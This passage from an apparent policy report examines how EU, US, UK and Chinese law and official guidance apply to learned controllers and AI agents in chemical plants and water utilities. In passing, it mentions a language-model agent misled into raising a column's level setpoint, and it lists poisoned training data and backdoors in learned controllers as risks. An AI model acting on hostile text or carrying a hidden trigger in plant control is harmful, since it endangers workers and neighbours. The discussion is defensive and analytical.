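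The utility would then need the documentation for a model that another company designed. The July amendment requires the original supplier to hand over technical documents, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. In the overfilled-tank example, the supplier would have had to disclose that its training data stopped at 110 litres a minute. A supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not change its product into a high-risk system, which gives suppliers of general-purpose controllers a reason to include this in their terms.

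A supplier of a component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

If a controller enters service before its high-risk date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. It's unclear how this applies to a product like Yokogawa's, which has common software but a separately trained policy for each plant, because each customer has a different model if the policy is part of the design.

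The original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so a major retraining can end the exemption. This gives the owner of an old controller a reason to put off retraining even when the model has drifted. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some publicly owned water utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Cybersecurity and major accidents in the EU

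NIS2 covers a much wider range of plants than the AI Act's list does. It applies to the energy sector, including oil refineries, as well as drinking water, waste water and chemical manufacturing. Most companies in these sectors fall under it if they have at least 50 staff or exceed a financial threshold. They must have measures for supplier security, safe software maintenance and recovery from incidents, whether or not they use AI.

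NIS2 makes directors personally responsible for approving the company's cybersecurity measures, overseeing them and taking training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for breaches. A board that agrees to a permanent cloud connection for a learned controller cannot leave the risk entirely to the IT department or the supplier.

A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. An incident does not have to involve an attacker. The early warning only has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act, so if an event is otherwise reportable, managers should not wait for investigators to determine whether a dirty gauge or a falsified signal caused it.

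The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers of digital products, including industrial software. Since September 2026, they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they will also have to design new products securely and supply security updates during a stated support period. A plant operator that retrains a model only for its own use does not normally become a manufacturer under this law, because it is not putting a product on the market.

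The Seveso III Directive will often matter most for a chemical plant. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities, whatever type of controller they use. The operator must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authority that it has done so. The operator's safety management system must include a procedure for planning modifications.

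If a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the plant operator must review its safety documents and inform the authority beforehand. Routine retraining within tested limits would probably not reach that threshold, but letting a model control the process directly instead of only advising operators, or removing a limit on its output, might. Operators of sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances also need a full safety report, which they must review at least every five years and after any such modification.

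### What injured people can recover

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the supplier delivers it on a disk or runs it in the cloud. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that the supplier was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

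An update such as retraining can bring an older controller under the new rules if it substantially modifies the controller, because the modified version then counts as newly supplied. A plant operator that substantially modifies a controller outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service can become liable as its manufacturer. A supplier that makes the modification itself remains liable, including for defects that its updates introduce.

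If solvent from the overfilled tank injures a neighbour and ruins their car, the neighbour can sue the supplier of the learned controller. Once the claim is plausible, the neighbour can also ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the training range, test results and update history. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the supplier cannot defeat the request on grounds of secrecy alone.

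If the supplier refuses to comply with the order, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court can also presume a defect, its link to the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The supplier can rebut each presumption. It may also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence would not cover a flow limit that the supplier's own engineers could read from the training data.

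The plant operator cannot use the directive to recover the cost of the tank, the lost solvent or the stoppage, because only natural persons can claim for their own harm and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The operator therefore depends on its contract, its insurance and national law. The neighbour may also have a claim against the operator under national law.

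The European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier for claimants alleging fault to obtain evidence and prove causation, which could have helped in claims against plant operators as well as suppliers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no likely agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on national rules, which differ between countries.

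### A retrained model under US process-safety law

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates dangerous processes through its Process Safety Management standard of 1992. The standard applies to listed chemicals above set quantities and to most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas. It does not mention AI, but several of its duties apply to a learned controller because the controller is part of the process's technology and equipment.

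The employer has to analyse the hazards of the process, including the consequences if controls fail, and repeat or revalidate the analysis every five years. For a column under a learned controller, the analysis should cover what happens if the model shuts the bottoms valve, receives a false level reading or stops responding. If the analysis assumes that a person will take over in four minutes, the employer needs evidence that this is possible.

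Retraining mainly concerns the standard's rules on management of change. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer also has to inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts, and update its safety information and procedures where necessary.

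The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", which means one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new valve with the same specification as the old one. A supplier would have a weak argument that a retrained model qualifies, even if its software, inputs and purpose are the same, because a learned policy usually has no written specification for the new version to satisfy. It is safer to treat every new set of weights as a change, with a shorter review when the model stays within tested limits.

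This review could have prevented the overfilled tank. To state the technical basis for the March update, an engineer would have had to ask what data the supplier used, and could then have compared the 110-litre limit with the production plan. The April increase might have needed its own review if it took the process outside its established limits. However, whether the standard applies depends on what the tank is for, because it exempts some flammable liquids that a company only stores in unpressurised tanks.

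These rules are hard to meet with a model that keeps learning while it runs. If its weights change every hour, nobody can review each version before use. An employer could instead assess in advance the range within which the model may change, but would have to show that every version in that range is safe. Freezing the model between reviews is much easier to justify.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel Risk Management Program, which aims to protect people and the environment outside the site. For the most hazardous processes, it has almost the same rules on hazard analysis and managing change. EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider additions made in 2024, but the basic rules on managing change are much older.

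### US utilities and incident reports

Federal law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems every five years, including the security of their computers and automated controls, and to certify to EPA that they have done so. The law does not require them to review a model each time it is retrained. In 2023, EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction the same year after states and water associations challenged it in court.

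A water utility can fall under the process-safety rules if it stores enough chlorine. The threshold is 1,500 pounds under OSHA's rule and 2,500 pounds under EPA's. Federal OSHA does not cover state and local government workers, so whether its standard protects the staff of a city-owned utility depends on the state.

The electricity industry has more specific security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid and its larger generators. Companies have to record the software on important control systems, authorise changes to it and manage supplier risk. These requirements could apply to a new model file. Companies also have to report certain cyber incidents within one hour of identifying them. The standards do not cover most chemical plants and water utilities.

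A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, creates a broader duty to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left the start date and exact coverage to a CISA rule, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it. Other reporting duties apply whether or not a computer was involved. OSHA requires employers to report a work-related death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. A company that releases more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance must notify the federal response centre immediately.

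### Britain and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act for industrial control. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says existing law applies to AI whenever it affects health and safety. HSE expects companies to assess the risks, including cyber threats, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. At sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, as Seveso III does in the EU.

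This approach avoids disputes over whether a controller is a "safety component", but it leaves plant operators less sure what testing a regulator will accept as sufficient. Northern Ireland differs because it still follows EU machinery law. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Commission will add the AI requirements to that law through further legislation.

China's Work Safety Law requires a company that adopts new technology or equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and give staff special training. These duties are broad enough to cover a machine-learning controller. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover an agent that a company uses only inside its own plant.

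In China, operators of critical information infrastructure, who can include energy and water companies, must test their network security at least once a year. Under reporting rules in force since November 2025, they must report more serious cyber incidents within one hour. An EU company has 24 hours to give its first warning.

### One model at two plants

Suppose a supplier sold the same level controller to a water utility and a chemical plant in 2026. The utility uses it on a tank that maintains pressure in a town's water mains. If the tank runs empty, dirty water can enter the pipes. The chemical plant uses it on a solvent vessel in a process covered by Seveso III. In January 2028, engineers at each company retrain the model on their own records to handle a higher flow than the supplier tested.

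The table is based on the assumptions that the member state has identified the utility as a critical entity, that the tank controller counts as a safety component, and that the chemical plant's controller is not part of a regulated product. The US rows list the duties that would apply if the same two plants were in the United States.

| Question | Water utility | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model high-risk under the AI Act? | Yes, once the substantial retraining ends its exemption | Probably not |
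| Who has the provider's duties? | The utility, because its engineers made the change | Nobody has the high-risk duties |
| What must happen before the new version runs in the EU? | Assessment against the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Review under the Seveso safety management system, and notice to the authority if the change could significantly affect major-accident hazards |
| Which EU cyber duties apply? | NIS2 | NIS2 |
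| What must happen before it runs in the United States? | No general federal review of the new model; the five-yearly risk assessment covers automated controls | OSHA management of change and usually EPA's equivalent, if quantities exceed the thresholds |
| What must follow an accident in the United States? | Notice to customers within 24 hours if their health is at immediate risk | Immediate notice of a large enough hazardous release |

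In the EU, the utility would have the heavier AI duties even if the solvent vessel could cause a worse accident. The utility could avoid becoming the provider by asking the supplier to retrain the model, but it would then have to share its data with the supplier and perhaps open a connection to its network. The supplier would also need to assess the new version before delivering it.

The chemical plant avoids that assessment, but its engineers still have to explain how the new model affects the hazards of the process. If they retrained it in February 2028 for another flow, they would have to ask the same questions again. The difference is sharper in the United States, where the chemical plant needs a documented review of the change before start-up, while federal law might let the water utility install its new model years before its next risk assessment is due.

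## Does official guidance close the gaps?

Official guidance covers most of the known weaknesses of machine-learning controllers, but nearly all of it is voluntary for plant operators. Nobody appears to have published evidence that following it prevents accidents or attacks in working plants. For now, the guidance is most useful as a list of questions to settle before letting a model control equipment.

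The fullest official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. Australia's cyber security centre led the work with CISA, and the other partners came from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, but plant operators may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

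### Four principles

The first principle is to understand AI, which includes knowing who is responsible for what. CISA compares this to cloud computing, where the customer and provider divide the security work. A plant operator should agree on roles with the model maker, the control equipment supplier and any integrator.

Staff also have to learn to check a model's output against physical evidence, such as other sensors or their own senses. In CyberScoop's example, a model flags an abnormal compressor temperature, and staff should compare it with readings on the plant floor before acting on it.

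The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the job. The plant operator should first ask whether an established technology would work, then weigh security, cost, complexity and the staff's ability to maintain the system. ENEOS Materials did something similar at Yokkaichi when it chose a column that conventional control had failed to automate. In its summary, the US National Security Agency more bluntly tells companies to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

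If a product contains AI, the agencies say the plant operator should demand a contract that states which AI features it has, where the models run and when the operator can switch them off. They also prefer sending data out of the plant to allowing standing access to its systems.

The third principle concerns governance and testing. Senior managers, process engineers and security staff should all take part in decisions about AI. Tests should start on simple simulations, move to realistic systems with real control hardware attached, and only then reach the live plant. Virtual controllers can speed up early tests when physical effects do not matter, but these effects do matter for a tank, because a slow valve can turn a harmless command into an overflow. Plant operators should also set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system.

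The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafe practices. The plant operator should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. Logs should record the model's decisions under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. If a model changes setpoints through an engineer's account, investigators may never learn whether the model or the engineer made a particular change.

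CISA also asks plant operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model makes 1,000 monthly forecasts for a fleet of generators, ten of which are about to fail. If it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines, it gives nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of its warnings are correct, and staff may soon stop reading them.

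The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, since the agencies do not define a safety decision. It clearly bars an agent from deciding whether to trip the reactor. It is less clear whether the rule bars an agent from raising a column's level setpoint, as the misled agent did. That was an ordinary operating change, but it left little margin below the limit.

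### What the agencies leave to the plant

The guidance imposes no requirements, and its disclaimer describes any action under it as voluntary. A court or regulator might still use it as evidence of what a careful company would do, depending on the country and the case.

The guidance's only worked example is a fictional assessment of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator. The company wants 30 days' warning of failures, 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The data can use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be "rare", but the example gives no figure for this.

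That example offers little guidance on closed-loop control. Its model reads data and produces a recommendation, which an engineer has up to 30 days to question, whereas a controller may act every few seconds. The example lists only one risk, that staff replace equipment too early, and omits the more dangerous error of missing a failure.

CISA and its partners set no numerical thresholds for returning to conventional control, and no single number would suit every plant. The right threshold depends on the process:

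takeover level = safe limit − (fastest rise × time the back-up needs)

If a tank's level must not exceed 90% and can rise by 2 percentage points a minute, a back-up that needs eight minutes to stop the rise has to take over at 74%. In a tank half the size, the same flow raises the level by 4 points a minute, so the threshold for taking over falls to 58%. The agencies could have shown a calculation like this and advised plant operators to record their own. Without that, a company can follow the advice and still choose a threshold that is far too high.

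The agencies also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", while warning that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice. Both statements can be true if the responsible humans include the engineers who choose the safeguards and the managers who pay for them. If a company takes "humans" to mean the operator at the screen, it creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The guidance recommends clear roles partly to avoid disputes over liability, but does not say which role should have which duty.

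The agencies' main advice on AI in active control is to limit its use without a person in the loop. Taken literally, this rules out closed-loop control. Plants that keep closed-loop control have to rely on automatic safeguards, which the agencies describe only in general terms.

The agencies encourage plant operators to look for models and tools that make AI decisions understandable, but call it an open question whether such techniques are adequate for OT. Most of these tools are meant for developers, and a control-room operator needs something different. The agencies also concede that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, and that AI systems may fail to meet the safety standards for industrial use.

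The named contributors include BP, which runs refineries, and five companies that sell networking or security products, but none of the suppliers of the learned controllers at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki or Jingbo. This may help explain why the advice is more detailed on data and connections than on control.

### Zero trust in old plants

Some of the missing practical detail is in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA and four other US government bodies published in April 2026. Under zero trust, a computer gets no permissions just for being inside the network. The system checks each request by identity and context, and its designers assume an intruder is already inside. The guide is meant mainly for federal sites and doesn't discuss AI models.

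The guidance describes the equipment that AI projects have to work with. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and their logs are often minimal. This undermines the earlier advice to log AI decisions under a separate identity, because a PLC that accepts commands from any computer cannot distinguish the learned controller from an intruder who imitates it.

In such cases, CISA recommends protecting the old device with separate equipment. A gateway can check who is sending a command before passing it on in the old format, and a jump host can require remote users to give a second proof of identity. For a learned controller, the gateway could also record which model sent each setpoint. An intruder already behind the gateway would bypass both the check and the record.

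Several other measures in the zero-trust guide fit learned controllers well:

- Permissions can apply to individual data points in a PLC, so a model could write the level setpoint and nothing else.
- Digital signatures can show that a command is genuine without encrypting it, which avoids delays and lets the plant keep running if a certificate expires.
- A formal review should cover the engineering, safety, operational and maintenance effects of each change, with a full backup immediately before and after it. For a retrained model, the backup should include the old weights.
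- Emergency accounts should let staff act quickly when normal access controls would slow them down.

The guide distinguishes two ways to detect intruders, which are comparing activity with a statistical baseline and defining valid behaviour in advance. Baselines work well in OT because the equipment behaves much the same from month to month. A learned controller makes them less reliable, because retraining can change its commands overnight. Plants that retrain often would probably do better to define valid ranges, though an attack that stays within those ranges would still go undetected.

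CISA also acknowledges that a tool that inventories every part of an OT network may be too expensive, as may a separate system for testing software patches. A plant that cannot afford to test a patch away from production will struggle to test a neural network that way. The fallback is to ask the supplier how it tested the product, but this again relies on the supplier to evaluate its own work.

### NIST and the electricity sector

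NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and adapts it to particular uses through documents called profiles. A profile for critical infrastructure would best fit AI-based process control. In April, Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) set out NIST's plan for such a profile, which would cover business IT, operational technology and industrial control systems. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the profile will give operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport specific practices "to consider", so it will not bind them either.

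A second profile deals with cybersecurity. NIST divided its preliminary draft into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and took comments until 30 January 2026. The document was still a draft in August, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), so a company that bought a controller that summer could not have relied on a finished version.

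Electricity companies have worked on AI in control rooms for longer. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on the subject in early 2022, which finished its report in mid-2024. CIGRE wanted grid operators to understand the technology's maturity, requirements and risks. It also hoped AI could help with data overload and the growing mental load on control-room staff.

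ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes learned models that give operators real-time insights and recommendations. These models work in advisory mode, so the paper is a better guide to displays and forecasts than to direct control. NERC has also examined AI in real-time operations, in a white paper that does not have the force of its mandatory standards. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC linked the interest in AI to the growing complexity of the power system.

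Process plants can follow the power sector in introducing AI as support for trained operators, but they cannot assume the same operating limits or response times, because a grid can become unstable within seconds while a distillation column may take an hour to drift.

### The coalition's 18 recommendations

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* appeared on 17 November 2026, after four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration cover basic cybersecurity, AI-based defences for OT, and the ability to keep essential services running during a disruption.

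The coalition is mainly worried about attackers who use AI, not about learned controllers that fail. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the coalition wants stronger requirements for secure product design, protection for old systems that nobody can patch, and more money for poorly funded operators. It also cites the SANS finding that few plants are fully able to run by hand for more than two days. This part of the programme would also help where no attacker is involved, because a plant with good manual fallback is better prepared for a faulty model.

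The coalition's members could profit from public money for OT security and from wider use of AI-based defences. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded it in 2022. All five sell security products for industrial systems, and Honeywell also sells AI for control rooms. The recommendations may still be right, but the case for AI-based defences needs independent evidence because an automatic response can itself interrupt a process.

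In October 2026 the coalition also urged CISA to issue a binding directive setting minimum security standards for OT that federal agencies own (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). Civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with control systems for power, water, access or ventilation. The directive would not cover a private refinery or a city's waterworks, though it might lead suppliers to improve the products they sell to everyone.

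### Uptake, cost and effect

There is no public count of plants that follow the December 2025 guidance. Accounts of AI adoption also differ. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain of the security company e2e-assure described adoption in industry as limited. Nine months later, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argued that adoption was moving faster than security monitoring. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Both could be right, since adoption can grow quickly from a low level.

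Some utilities have not followed even basic security advice, and they are unlikely to run adversarial tests on a neural network. Greig reports that the 2026 attacks reached hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices should not have been online, had default passwords or none, and sat on networks that were not separated from other systems. Security agencies have warned against all of this for years.

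Neglect only partly explains why gaps remain. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was good but 15 or 20 years late. Many plants cannot easily replace old equipment, and sometimes cannot even isolate it without disrupting service. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, found that differences in resources between infrastructure providers strongly affect their use of AI and their ability to manage its risks.

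Much of the cost of these safeguards is fixed, so it burdens small plants more. Suppose a test system, extra logging and staff training cost 200,000 dollars a year. A refinery that saves 5 million dollars a year from a learned controller can easily pay that, but a waterworks that saves 50,000 would lose money. The waterworks should keep its conventional controller, a choice the guidance supports. The danger is that it installs the learned controller anyway and skips the tests.

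Measuring the effect on accidents would be difficult even with good records. If the yearly rates of serious incidents are a without the guidance and b with it, a study needs roughly this many plant-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.8 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

A study comparing two groups of plants would need about 4,700 plant-years in each group to detect a fall from one incident per 100 plants a year to one per 200. Learned controllers probably run no more than a few hundred units today. Researchers could get answers much sooner from drills, by measuring how often the fallback works, how long operators take to regain control and how many false readings they catch.

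The table lists the main problems and the measures that guidance and law offer to address them. "High-risk" has the meaning given in the EU's AI Act.

| Problem | Measure offered | Who carries it out | Binding? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False live readings | Independent sensors, safe ranges, anomaly detection | Plant operator | Advice; resilience is a legal requirement for high-risk AI | In simulations and on testbeds, with mixed results |
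| Poisoned data or a backdoor | Control of training data, component lists, adversarial testing | Supplier and plant operator | Same as for false readings | Protected data helped in simulation; retraining did not reliably remove a robot arm's backdoor |
| Permanent outside connections | Outbound-only data, jump hosts, short sessions | Plant operator and supplier | General security duties under NIS2 in the EU; mostly advice in the US outside the power grid | Established practice; effect with learned controllers not measured |
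| A misled or erratic language-model agent | No safety decisions, narrow write access, human approval | Plant operator | Mostly advice | Rosenthal tested automatic checks on a simulated column, but not against hostile text |
| Operators who cannot take over in time | Manual practice, thresholds for returning to conventional control | Plant operator | Human oversight for high-risk AI; the thresholds are advice | Simulator studies cover AI advice, not takeover from a failing learned controller |
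| Model drift | Regular validation and performance reviews | Plant operator and supplier | Monitoring for high-risk AI; otherwise mostly advice | Recalibration helped in Jang and colleagues' simulations |
| Wrong commands that create danger | Failsafe modes and a separate safety system | Plant operator and integrator | General safety duties at sites under Seveso III or OSHA's process-safety rule | Long experience with safety systems; filters for learned controllers mostly in simulation |
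| Unsafe updates or retraining | Off-line tests, change review, backups | Supplier and plant operator | Change review at the same sites | Effect on learned controllers not measured |
| Decisions nobody can reconstruct | Logs of inputs and outputs under a separate AI identity | Plant operator, and supplier for cloud models | Logging for high-risk AI, kept for at least six months | No published test in a plant accident |
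| Companies that blame one another | Written roles, disclosure and audit rights | Plant operator, supplier and integrator | Only once they are in a contract | Unknown, because few contracts are public |
| Blame that falls on the control-room operator | Clear procedures and authority to intervene | Plant management | Competent, authorised overseers for high-risk AI | No |
| AI-equipped attackers who exploit basic weaknesses | Secure products, funding, basic security, manual fallback | Congress, agencies, suppliers and plant operators | The coalition's recommendations are not law | The full set is untested |
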